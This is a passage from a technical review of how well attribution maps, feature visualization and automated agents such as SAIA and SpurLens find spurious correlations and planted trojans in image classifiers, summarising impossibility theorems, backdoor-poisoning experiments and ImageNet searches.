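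The watermark in this experiment was always in the same place, so for networks trained on the uneven version, its absence was a sign of a cat. Yet on images without a watermark, the ratio was around 1, so the empty area got no more attribution than the rest of the picture. Birchfield's maps had often highlighted an empty corner, but the missing marker was a much stronger clue in Birchfield's experiment because every automobile in the training set had the marker and no cat did.

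### What the impossibility theorems say

If maps follow edges more than the network's reasoning, a better method may not fix the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a limit that applies to a whole group of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP. These methods are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference in score between the image and the baseline. They are also linear, meaning that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

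The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the score responds when one feature changes within some range around its present value. It makes two assumptions:

- **The baseline reaches outside that range.** A black baseline usually does, because most pixels of interest are far from black.
- **The network could be any of a rich set of functions.** The set has to include functions made of straight pieces that match the behavior in question within the range and do something else outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can represent these.

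Suppose the user has a rule that reads the attribution and decides whether the score is sensitive to the feature. Let sensitivity be the rule's chance of flagging a network that is sensitive, and specificity its chance of clearing one that is not, each for the network on which the rule does worst. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

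The proof builds networks that behave differently near the image but get the same attribution. The table illustrates this with a film that has t = 0.8 and three networks that respond differently to the tag.

| Response to the tag | Effect of a slightly clearer tag | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat to t = 0.5, then rises by 6 per unit | Score rises | 6 | 1.8 |
| Rises to 1.8 by t = 0.5, then stays flat | None | 0 | 1.8 |
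| Rises to 3 by t = 0.5, then falls by 4 per unit | Score falls | −4 | 1.8 |

Integrated gradients depend on the total change between the baseline and the film, which is 1.8 for all three networks, whereas the gradient differs between them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always distinguish them if the change is small enough, but it gives no guarantee about larger changes.

Attribution maps can still help find a tag despite the theorem. The engineer usually wants to know what would happen if the tag were gone, not if it became slightly clearer. In all three networks, removing the tag lowers the score by 1.8, exactly the figure that integrated gradients give. The two figures match because the baseline happens to be a film without a tag, and the tag and the evidence contribute separately to the score.

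When features interact, this agreement no longer holds. Suppose the score is 4·min(1, a + t), so that either feature alone gives the full score. On a film with both, integrated gradients give each feature 2 points, but removing the tag leaves the score at 4, so occlusion would give the tag 0. The classifier still has the flaw, because adding a tag to a healthy knee would raise the score from 0 to 4. An engineer testing a suspected tag should therefore add it to films outside the target class, as in Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score.

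The theorem is also about the worst case, and training might tend to produce networks for which attributions are more informative. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of three collections of small images, including CIFAR-10. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and tested whether the attributions predicted which changes affected the output most. Integrated gradients, SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to chance. On tabular data, such as credit applications, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. The image result is discouraging, but changing a single pixel is very different from adding a tag, which changes hundreds of pixels together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and a positive result for methods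 that score a whole group.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the network directly. If the score can't change faster than a known rate L, a user can try n random values of one feature within a distance δ and look for a change larger than ε. This never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tries give a sensitivity of 92%. When ten pixels of a watermark are treated as separate features, a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 tries, and the number grows exponentially with more pixels. So many tries are needed because the tester doesn't know what to change. Someone who suspects a particular watermark can avoid them by inserting or removing the whole watermark.

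### How priors shape a synthesized picture

Synthesis tools need priors, which are assumptions about what a readable picture looks like. A regularizer or an image generator can impose one. Without a prior, the search may produce a noise pattern that scores higher than the tag but appears in no real X-ray.

A penalty on noise solves this problem, but it also lowers the tag's score if the tag contains fine lettering that the penalty discourages. With the original weights, a full tag scores 3 and the genuine evidence scores 2, so a penalty of more than 1 on the tag is enough to keep it out of the finished picture. The engineer can't tell from that picture what the penalty removed.

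Casper and colleagues suggest using several tools at once because each enforces a different prior. These different priors could also explain why, in their survey, tools with an image generator did best on everyday objects and the CPPN did best on patches. But they would not have led us to predict that two tools with a generator would get opposite results on the fork.

A strong prior can also cause a false alarm. If tags are common in the X-rays used to train a generator, it might draw a tag on its Grade 2 pictures for that reason alone, even if the network under investigation ignores tags.

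Tagade and Rumbelow (*Prototype Generation*, 2023) try to set the strength of the prior by measurement instead of by eye. They choose the random transformations that make the network's internal activations for the synthetic picture most similar to its average activations for real images of the class. The tuning needs real images, so it depends more on data than the method itself does.

They also show how to use a synthetic picture to form predictions and then test them on photographs. Their picture for the class "academic gown" contained a prominent light-skinned face, so they predicted that the network, a ResNet-18, would do worse on darker-skinned people in gowns. In the photographs they collected, accuracy was 72.5% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people, but with about 50 photographs per group, a gap of that size could be chance. They also predicted that a face would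 make the network mistake a mortarboard, the square graduation cap, for a gown. Accuracy on mortarboards was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25.

### Does a network process synthetic pictures like photographs?

A network can give a picture a high class score while processing it differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on Inception-V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They made feature visualizations for the outputs of ten random classes and recorded the activations in every layer. They compared these with the activations for photographs of the same class using a rank correlation, which measures similarity in the order of the values, not their size.

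The similarity scores are scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, the activations for a synthetic cat resembled those for a real cat no more than an airplane's did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

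Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar image produces unusual activations, using photographs of things that belong to none of the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, two such photographs of the same kind of thing had more similar activations than the visualizations and ImageNet photographs did. A change of subject alone therefore does not explain the result.

Tagade and Rumbelow replied that better pictures can pass the test. In ResNet-18, their prototypes had an average correlation of 0.54 with a class's mean activations, compared with 0.50 for photographs of the class and 0.41 for photographs of other classes. In Inception-V1, the figures were 0.56, 0.50 and 0.40. They also made three pictures with Lucent, the software Casper and colleagues used for feature visualization, which searches over waves by default. In ResNet-18, these scored only 0.22 to 0.33, lower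 than photographs of other classes.

The reply is only partly convincing. Tagade and Rumbelow compared each picture with an average over 100 photographs, whereas Geirhos and colleagues compared individual images. A single photograph has quirks that an average lacks, so comparing with an average favors a picture that combines typical features of a class. Natural activations also did not make the pictures more useful for finding trojans, since Prototype Generation came last among the four featured entries in the 2024 competition.

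A picture can pass the test and still hide a spurious correlation. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network trained on pictures in which every cow stands on grass. Suppose one of its units responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would activate the unit and pass the test, but a viewer would conclude that the unit detects cows. The two-input network has the same problem when there is no budget. The best picture shows both arthritis and a tag, so a viewer can't tell which of them raised the score.

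Geirhos and colleagues also proved theorems about feature visualization. For neural networks in general, someone who knows only the highest and lowest scores and the inputs that produce them can predict the score of any other input no better than by always guessing the midpoint between those two scores. This is true even if the score can only rise as an input increases.

In the hospital tag example, a second network could score films by 2a + 30·max(0, t − 0.9). Like the original, it has a maximum of 5 for a film with full evidence and a full tag, and a minimum of 0 for a film with neither, so the synthesized pictures could be identical. But on a healthy knee with a slightly unclear tag, t = 0.8, the original network gives 1.8 and the second gives 0. The picture shows the tag in both cases but not how clear the tag has to be to cause errors.

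Like the theorem about attribution, this result is about guarantees. In a 2021 experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people did better than chance when they used feature visualizations to judge which of two photographs would strongly activate a unit. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because a viewer's guesses can be right for a particular network even though the viewer can't know in advance whether they will be. They recommend feature visualization for exploring a network, not for confirming a claim about it. An engineer looking for an unknown signal is exploring. She needs one picture that suggests hospital tags, and she can then test tags on real X-rays.

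### Signals that cover the whole image

Both families do badly on diffuse signals, but for different reasons. Adebayo and colleagues' attribution maps could hardly locate a blurred background, and people in Casper and colleagues' surveys rarely recognized a style from synthesized pictures.

Attribution maps can't usefully locate a diffuse signal, such as the faint texture, because they spread its contribution thinly over many pixels. The methods also tend to mark sharp details, which a blur removes. It is hard to say what a correct map of a diffuse signal would look like. Zhou and colleagues' test of correctness requires the inserted feature to affect only part of the image, because otherwise there is no region that the map should single out.

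Synthesis struggles with styles partly because a patch covers too little of the image. Let t now be the share of an image that has a jellybean texture, with the same threshold of 0.5. A patch 64 pixels square covers 8% of a photograph, so even a patch made entirely of jellybeans would leave t at about 0.08. The score would not change, and the gradient would give the search no direction, however many times the engineer ran it. A real network may respond to smaller areas of texture, but a patch is still a poor way to represent a style.

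Feature visualization can cover the whole image, so it avoids this limit. But people did no better with it on styles, and priors may be one reason. A CPPN can't easily draw wood grain, and a penalty on differences between neighboring pixels discourages such textures. Even if the texture appears, a viewer may mistake it for the surface of an object and try to name the object.

A blur would probably be harder still. Many tools favor smooth pictures for every class, so a soft background would look like normal output. This is a guess, because the 2023 benchmark and the 2024 competition did not include a blur. Casper and colleagues tested attribution only on patches, so there is no comparison of the two families on the same diffuse trojan.

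Dividing the image into something other than pixels can make attribution more suitable for diffuse signals. Clark and colleagues also altered the lightness of whole images and represented each image by its hue, lightness and saturation, so they could measure the share of attribution that went to lightness across the whole image. They report that the results agree with those for the watermark, so the attributions again followed the appearance of the test image more than what the network had learned. Someone also has to think of lightness as a possible signal before making the map.

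## Do results on planted trojans carry over to ordinary spurious correlations?

Results on planted trojans carry over only in part to ordinary spurious correlations. Networks usually learn a trojan more strongly than an ordinary spurious signal, so synthesis can bring out the trojan more easily. Attribution maps start at a disadvantage in trojan tests because the usual test images don't contain the trigger. They often wouldn't have this disadvantage in practice, because an ordinary spurious signal is present in the data the network learned it from. Researchers have also used both kinds of tool on ordinary models and found correlations that nobody had planted.

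### How wrong labels strengthen a signal

Suppose a training photograph shows a dog with a smiley pasted in, and its label is "bullfrog". Nothing in the picture except the smiley predicts that label. A tagged Grade 2 X-ray film, by contrast, also shows real signs of Grade 2 arthritis, so a classifier can learn to predict the grade from those signs, the tag, or both.

The usual training loss is L = −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives the labeled class c. Its derivative with respect to the class score is

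∂L/∂f_c = −(1 − p)

The size of this derivative determines how much an image affects the next training step. If the network already gives a tagged film a 90% probability of Grade 2 because of the bone spurs, the size is 0.1. For the dog with the smiley, p starts near 0 and the size is close to 1, so the step towards using the smiley is about ten times as large. But if the network learns the tag first, p is already high on tagged films, so it learns little about bone spurs from them.

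In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors of both kinds in small networks trained on CIFAR-10. Some of the training images with a trigger had wrong labels, and others kept their correct ones. The table gives the networks' accuracy on validation images with the trigger added to all of them, so lower accuracy means a stronger trigger. Without the trigger, accuracy was 86% to 87%.

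| Labels on the trigger images | Poison ratio | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (two setups) | 1.5% | 19.9% and 49.6% |
| Wrong (two setups) | 5% | 12.9% and 10.7% |
| Correct, genuine features distorted | 1.5% | 75.6% |
| Correct, genuine features distorted | 5% | 41.9% |
| Correct, genuine features intact | 5% | 71.7% |
| Correct, genuine features intact | 10% | 52.1% |

At a ratio of 5%, wrong labels brought accuracy close to 10%, about the lowest possible, because a tenth of the images belong to the target class. Correct labels left it at 72%. Accuracy fell to 42% when the images were first distorted to make their genuine features harder to learn, as expected if the trigger and genuine features compete. The comparison is rough because the setups may also have differed in other ways, such as the trigger.

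Casper and colleagues warn that finding trojans may be much easier than debugging a real network, because the associations that trojans create are so strong. A trojan may also be easier to recognize, because its trigger usually has nothing to do with the target class. A fork looks odd in a picture made for "cicada", but a viewer who sees water in a picture made for "drake" may not realize how much the network depends on it, because water looks normal there.

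### Is a trojan different in kind from a natural feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. Many defenses use an approach from robust statistics and look for the altered training images as outliers. This approach works in statistics because the statistician knows roughly what shape the clean data should have, such as a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

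Two examples support the argument. In the first, the researchers pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs and left the labels alone. Adding a hat to a photograph of something else then pushed the trained network towards "cat". The altered images are at least somewhat realistic and their labels are right, so it is unclear why a detector should flag them. In the second, the researchers left the training data unchanged and found that inserting a tennis ball into a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet network predict "tennis ball". Earlier work had found a similar effect with antlers and "deer". Tennis balls and antlers are genuine signs of their classes, but they affect the network much as a trigger does, so distinguishing them from the hat requires knowledge of the task.

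Every defense therefore relies on some assumption, and each assumption can fail:

- Some defenses assume that images with the trigger form a separate group in the network's activations. An attacker who knows this can design a trigger that avoids it.
- Others assume that the trigger is small or has a particular shape. The hat breaks this assumption.
- A third approach assumes that training on trigger images does not improve accuracy on clean ones. Correctly labeled trigger images can break this assumption.
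- Certified defenses assume that common features are enough for good accuracy, so that they can ignore anything rare. In real collections, many useful features appear in only a few images.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the network's average performance on images with a certain feature when k training images contained that feature. The feature's strength is

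s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature is strong if one extra training example containing it makes a large difference to a network's output. To estimate strengths without knowing the feature in advance, the researchers trained 100,000 networks for each setup on random subsets of the data, usually half, and fitted a linear model that predicts a network's output from the images in its training set. They then searched for groups of images that strongly supported one another.

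Removing the most suspicious 10% of images (20% in one setup) and retraining raised accuracy on trigger images to between 83% and 85% in all eight setups and lowered accuracy on clean images by two or three points. One setup initially violated the assumption because half of its training set already contained so many trigger images that adding more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets solved the problem.

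The assumption is much less safe for an accidental signal. A hospital tag may not be the strongest feature in a collection of X-rays, and the strongest one may be genuine. A tool that does well on trojans because it relies on one of their peculiarities, such as a compact trigger, may therefore miss an ordinary spurious signal. A tool that finds influential features of every kind could find the signal, but it would also return genuine features, so a person would have to separate the two.

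### The chance of meeting the signal

If a share q of an investigator's images contain the signal, the chance of meeting at least one among n random images is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table applies this to a planted trojan and to two spurious signals in ordinary collections.

| Images the investigator opens | Share with the signal | Number opened | Chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation photographs, smiley trojan | 0 | Any | 0 |
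| Random training photographs, smiley trojan | 1 in 3,000 | 100 | 3.3% |
| Training photographs labeled "bullfrog", smiley trojan | About 25% | 20 | Over 99% |
| Horse photographs with a source tag | About 20% | 20 | 99% |
| Hummingbird photographs with a visible bird feeder | 15% | 20 | 96% |

The figure for "bullfrog" follows from the design of the benchmark. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs, or 1,300 per class, and one in 3,000 of the total is about 430. After the relabeling, all 430 are in the "bullfrog" class and make up about a quarter of its photographs. An investigator with the altered training set could find the smiley by looking through the photographs in that class.

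Casper and colleagues withheld images containing the trigger in their synthesis tests. Without such images, attribution maps have no trigger to mark. This restriction is realistic for someone who downloads a network from a stranger, but less so for a developer checking her own network who still has the training data. Benchmarks that withhold trigger images therefore favor synthesis, and their results provide little evidence about which family of methods would help the developer more.

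### A tag on horse photographs

An investigator can see a signal many times without noticing it. PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, was a popular benchmark for years, but apparently nobody had noticed that about a fifth of its horse photographs have a small source tag near the bottom.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a Fisher vector classifier that depended on this tag. This older design summarizes local patterns in an image and then computes a weighted sum. The paper compares it with a neural network first trained on ImageNet. The two were almost equally good at recognizing horses, with average precision of 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network.

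The researchers made attribution maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model and divides its output score among the pixels. The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's maps highlighted the corner with the tag, which led the researchers to a correlation they had not suspected.

The map alone would be weak evidence, as Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment showed, but Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer recognized the horse. When they added the tag to a photograph of a sports car, the classifier predicted "horse". Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network. A correlation in a dataset therefore doesn't affect every model trained on that dataset, and the researchers suggest that the network's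 earlier training on a larger, more varied collection protected it.

### Grouping maps to find what people miss

The neural network also had a flaw, which Lapuschkin and colleagues missed when they looked through its maps for all 20 classes. They later found it with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which makes a map for every image in a class, shrinks each map to a 20 by 20 grid, and groups maps that mark similar areas. A person then examines a few groups instead of hundreds of maps.

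SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's attribution maps for horse images into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags on portrait-format photographs, and tags on landscape-format ones. The researchers already knew about the tag by then. In the neural network's maps for airplane images, one group unexpectedly highlighted the top and bottom borders of the image.

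The borders appeared because the network needed square images, and the researchers filled the extra space by repeating the pixels at the edge of each photograph. Airplane photographs often have plain blue sky at the edge, so their borders were often plain blue. To test whether the network used these borders, the researchers filled the space in other ways. Random noise lowered the airplane score the most. Plain borders in a suitable color raised the airplane score on photographs without airplanes.

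This is good evidence that attribution maps can expose an unsuspected signal in an ordinary neural network, provided the signal is in the images and someone looks at many maps together. However, Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy struggles with complex features and with severe imbalance, where only a few images break the correlation. If nearly every airplane had the same border, there might be no second group to make the border stand out.

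Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, compare attribution maps from three networks: the one under investigation, a reference network trained on balanced data, and a network trained to predict a suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex. They look for areas where the first network's map resembles the attribute network's in a way that the reference network's map does not explain, then group the images by the patterns they find.

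They tested this on five image collections, including faces, chest X-rays and skin lesions, with ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that relates patches of an image to one another. For the faces, the task was to recognize blond hair, and the training set had 4,500 blond women but only 500 blond men. Among the ten images most typical of one group, nine showed men, eight showed blond hair, and the network misclassified nine. The researchers also used the groups to rank new images by risk, and the riskiest fifth contained well over a fifth of the errors.

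However, the method does not find unsuspected signals, because a user has to name the attribute and have enough labeled data to train the reference network. It helps an investigator who already suspects an attribute see where and on which images it matters. Achara and colleagues also created the correlations themselves.

### Searching ImageNet class by class

Two research groups have searched ImageNet for spurious features without listing candidates first. Both showed people attribution maps, synthesized pictures and training photographs side by side.

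Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, examined 232 classes using a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes, because individual neurons in such networks often respond to features that people can recognize. For each class, they chose the five neurons in the penultimate layer that contributed most to the class score. Five crowdworkers judged whether each neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. The workers saw the five photographs that activated the neuron most, maps of where it responded, and versions of the photographs altered to activate it more strongly.

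When a map was ambiguous, the altered photograph sometimes showed which feature the neuron responded to. One map covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and optimizing the image made the wires more prominent, so the neuron apparently responded to wires. In another case, the map alone showed that a neuron responded to the ground and not to the water or the sky.

The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 neurons to be spurious for their class, and these affected 93 classes. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the search to all 1,000 classes. It found that 630 of 5,000 class-neuron pairs were spurious, and that 357 classes had at least one such pair. In 15 classes, all five neurons were spurious. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the class. One neuron that probably responds to mountains was spurious for "ski" and "marmot" but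 genuine for "volcano".

Singla and Feizi identified spurious features from the neurons of one network, then tested whether an ordinary ResNet-50 also relied on them by adding noise to the marked regions. The ResNet-50 recognized drakes in 95.4% of the original photographs. Noise on a spurious region, such as the water, lowered this accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a genuine region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some genuine one.

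Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, object that this kind of test does not show whether a spurious feature is enough to produce the class by itself. They call a feature harmful only if it does. They also searched a network trained to resist adversarial changes, but split each class score into components that capture the main ways in which training images of the class differ:

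f_c(x) = constant + Σ_l α_l(x)

Here α_l(x) is the contribution of component l to the score for image x. The synthesis step starts from a gray image and maximizes a single α_l instead of the whole score, so the strongest features of a class don't crowd out the others as they do in ordinary synthesis. For "hummingbird", one component produced a picture of a bird feeder with no bird.

A machine learning researcher reviewed ten components per class, looking at the synthesized picture for each component, the five training photographs with the highest values of α_l, and Grad-CAM maps of all six images. A component counted as spurious if the picture mainly showed something other than the class, the photographs consistently contained it, and the maps mostly marked areas away from the class object. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours overall. After a second person removed doubtful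 cases, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contained the spurious feature but not the class. Four ImageNet networks classified photographs of bird feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird", including some that showed bees, which have their own ImageNet class. This is direct evidence that ordinary networks have this flaw. It also shows that a feature present in only 15% of a class's training images can determine a prediction.

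We can't tell from these searches how much the synthesized pictures contributed. Neuhaus and colleagues write that the components and their top training photographs are in principle enough to identify a spurious feature, and that the synthesized pictures are most useful for judging how harmful it is. They also say that their procedure would produce meaningless noise on an ordinary network, without the special training. That training may also affect what the searches find. Among the 42 pretrained models that Singla and colleagues tested, it made ResNets more sensitive to spurious features, so a developer should check each result on the network she intends to use.

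Nobody has a complete list of the spurious features in ImageNet, so we can't tell how many either search missed. Singla and Feizi expect their approach to fail on signals that have no location in the image, such as a person's gender or race.

### What SNAFUE found in an ordinary network

SNAFUE uses synthetic patches to pick real images that change a prediction when pasted into another image. Casper and colleagues ran it on an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They first tried to reproduce all nine successful attacks of this kind that they knew of from earlier ImageNet studies, in which people had found them through interpretation and trial and error. SNAFUE found effective patches in every case. Most searches found features like those in the earlier studies, and some also found new ones.

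Then they searched without a particular flaw in mind. For each of the 1,000 classes, they took the five classes that the network most often confused with it and looked for patches that cause each confusion. They also tried 100 pairs of unrelated classes, with clothing as the source and traffic objects as the target. A patch's success rate is the share of images with the patch that the network assigns to the target class, minus the share without it.

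| | Similar classes | Unrelated classes |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches selected | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches with a success rate of at least 50% | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Pairs in which some patch fooled the network at least once | 4,999 | 87 |

These associations are far weaker than planted ones. The four patch triggers in the 2023 benchmark worked on 92% to 98% of images and covered about 8% of each image, whereas SNAFUE's patches covered about 15%. But even a genuine feature often fails when it is pasted in as a small picture. When Casper and colleagues used patches cut from photographs of the target class itself, only 10.4% of the patches succeeded at least half the time between similar classes.

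For unrelated classes, the synthetic patches usually fooled the network on more than half of the images, but the natural patches chosen to resemble them rarely did. A synthetic patch can therefore show that a network is easy to fool without leading to any real object that fools it. This limitation matters less for the knee X-rays, since neighboring grades of arthritis are similar classes.

Without being told to look for cats, SNAFUE found that pasting a cat into a photograph of an envelope makes the network predict "carton". Similarly, pasting a small child into a photograph of a tandem bicycle makes it predict "tricycle". Casper and colleagues attribute both errors to biases in the training data. This is plausible, since people often photograph cats in boxes and children on tricycles, but the paper does not include data on how often these combinations occur in ImageNet.

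Casper and colleagues explain other errors they found differently. Black and white birds push the network towards "killer whale", and red or orange cars push it towards "fiddler crab". They think the network represents the bird and the whale, or the car and the crab, too similarly, even though the two need not appear together in the training photographs. If so, these errors are not spurious correlations in the data, and removing a few misleading photographs would not correct them. The 2023 benchmark can't measure how well a tool distinguishes errors caused by the data from errors caused by similar representations, because Casper and colleagues planted all twelve trojans by altering the training data.

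Casper and colleagues list five ways in which SNAFUE can fail. The pool may lack the relevant feature, or SNAFUE may fail to find it. The images it selects may also resemble the target class, share too many features or have nothing obvious in common. For example, patches meant to make the classifier label damselflies as dragonflies had no clear visual similarity to one another.

Making more synthetic patches doesn't seem to help, as results were about the same with any number from 4 to 64, probably because the patches were redundant. Casper and colleagues caution that redundant patches may not reveal every weakness between two classes. This is a greater problem for ordinary networks than for the trojan benchmark, where each target class had one planted trigger to find. A network trained on hospital X-rays may have learned to predict the same grade from a tag, a scanner's signature and a patient's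 position, and a search that keeps returning the tag would miss the other two.

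## Do tools that generate test images and check their own guesses do better?

An attribution map or a synthesized picture can suggest that a network relies on a hospital tag, but someone still has to test whether it does. DeGrave and colleagues ran this kind of test by swapping markers between X-rays, and Lapuschkin and colleagues by editing a source tag out of horse photographs. Newer tools automate the testing with language models and image generators. Their findings are better supported because each one comes with a measured effect. But the main studies of these tools do not compare them with attribution maps or feature synthesis on the same flawed networks, so it is unknown whether they find more spurious correlations.

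The tools repeat four steps:

1. Propose a signal in words, such as "a text label in the corner".
2. Generate, edit or collect images with the signal and without it.
3. Run the classifier on both sets and measure the difference: effect = average score with the signal − average score without it.
4. If the effect is small or inconsistent, revise the guess and start again.

### An agent that designs its own experiments

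Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, gave the whole loop to a program called SAIA, which runs on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA receives a classifier and the name of a class. It writes short Python programs, looks at the results and decides what to try next. The programs can do the following:

- score any image with the classifier
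- retrieve the 15 ImageNet images with the highest scores
- draw a new image from a written description
- edit an existing image according to a written instruction
- describe images, or summarize what several of them have in common
- display images and scores in a running log

Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes descriptions of 20 test images. All 20 show the object, but only ten have the attribute that supposedly raises the score. An image generator produces the images, and the classifier scores them. If the average scores with and without the attribute are too close, SAIA analyzes these images alongside ten high-scoring real ones and begins another round. In one case, it first concluded that a classifier gave higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings. Among the test images, bears that a child was playing with scored highest, so SAIA changed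 its hypothesis.

Li and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds, but most runs stopped after two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each takes 10 to 20 minutes.

### The benchmark of 130 models

To test SAIA, Li and colleagues assembled 130 models, each from two existing programs. The first detects an object, such as a bird, and gives it a score O(x). The second checks for an attribute, such as a beach background. The combined model returns

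score = O(x) if the attribute is present, and (1 − α) · O(x) if it is absent

where α is the strength of the dependence. (Li and colleagues call α itself the multiplier, but they also treat larger values as stronger dependence, which fits 1 − α.) With α = 0.9, a bird that would score 0.8 on a beach scores 0.08 in a forest.

The 18 kinds of dependence cover five colors, two materials, six settings, the state of the object (such as whether an umbrella is open), and whether the person with the object is male, female, young or old. Thirty of the models reverse a stereotype. For example, one apron detector responds more strongly to aprons on men.

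This design makes the right answer certain, but no network in the benchmark learned its flaw from data. For most models, the attribute checker also works from a written description, so the dependence can be expressed in words. This suits a tool that makes its guesses in words. The benchmark includes nothing like the traces a particular scanner leaves in its images, which may be hard to describe.

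The main measure, the predictiveness score, resembles SAIA's own check. It uses ten generated images that should score high according to the description and ten that should score low, and counts how often the model's scores match those predictions. A worthless description would be right about half the time.

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three other methods. The first writes a description from the highest-scoring real images and does no experiments. The second, modeled on an earlier agent called MAIA, experiments but does not check its conclusion afterward. The third runs ten of these MAIA-style agents and keeps the most predictive answer. The third comparison matters because the ten agents together, like SAIA, get several attempts at a test much like the one used to grade SAIA.

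SAIA's predictiveness rose over the rounds and exceeded that of all three competing methods at both α = 0.9 and α = 0.5. It approached the score of a correct description that the researchers supplied. In a second test, GPT-4 chose which of two answers was closer to the correct description. For the stronger dependences, it chose SAIA's answer 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the competing method, which is a modest advantage over the 50% that would be a tie.

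None of the competing methods used attribution maps or feature visualization. The benchmark therefore shows that an agent does better when it checks its conclusions, but not that the agent outperforms either tool.

### How much the agent knew in advance

SAIA was not told which attribute mattered, but its instructions named the class, directed it to look for biases, and listed four types: contextual, demographic, technical and spurious. They also gave two examples of a correct answer, a preference for white dogs and a preference for surfboards on a beach. White objects and beach settings are both among the 18 kinds of dependence.

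SAIA also had access to real images that scored high, and these often contained the signal. An engineer whose films all lack tags would not have this advantage. Every model in the benchmark had a dependence, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate.

SAIA's descriptions were less predictive for the models that reverse a stereotype. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's priors limit its guesses. This could make it harder to find unknown spurious correlations, which are often unexpected.

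Ten further models depended on two attributes each. When a model required both attributes, SAIA identified both in four cases out of five. When either was enough, it identified both in only one case out of five and neither in three. One of these models responded to benches that were wooden or on a beach, and SAIA concluded that it gave higher scores to traditional park benches in natural settings. A simple comparison of wooden and metal benches fails here because a metal bench on a beach still gets a high score, which makes wood look irrelevant.

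SAIA also examined two widely used models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8. Li and colleagues then checked its conclusions on real photographs with and without the attribute. The two models' scores are on different scales, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Model and concept | Attribute | Generated images, with / without | Real images, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
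| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | Seen from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The effect had the same direction on real images as on generated ones every time, but its size could differ. For a fifth concept, wine glasses in CLIP, the difference shrank from 0.06 on generated images to 0.01 on real ones. The size of an effect on generated images is therefore a poor guide to how much the signal matters in practice.

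### SpurLens and the cues in real photographs

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) looks for spurious cues in multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. It generates guesses in words but tests them on existing photographs, so it does not depend on an image generator.

For each object, GPT-4 suggests 32 things that often appear near it. Further questions to GPT-4 remove anything that is part of the object or hard to detect. A separate detection program then scores every photograph of the object for each remaining cue. SpurLens takes the 50 or 100 photographs with the highest scores for a cue and the same number with the lowest, and asks the model whether it sees the object:

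gap = share of "yes" answers with the cue − share of "yes" answers without it

SpurLens reports the cue with the largest gap in recognition rate between images with and without it. On COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognized objects 88.0% of the time with the chosen cue and 67.6% without it. SpurLens can also test photographs that do not contain the object. In such photographs from ImageNet, GPT-4o-mini reported the object in 5.2% of answers when the cue was present and 0.2% when it was not. For Qwen3.5, a model from 2026, the rates were 18.8% and 1.9%.

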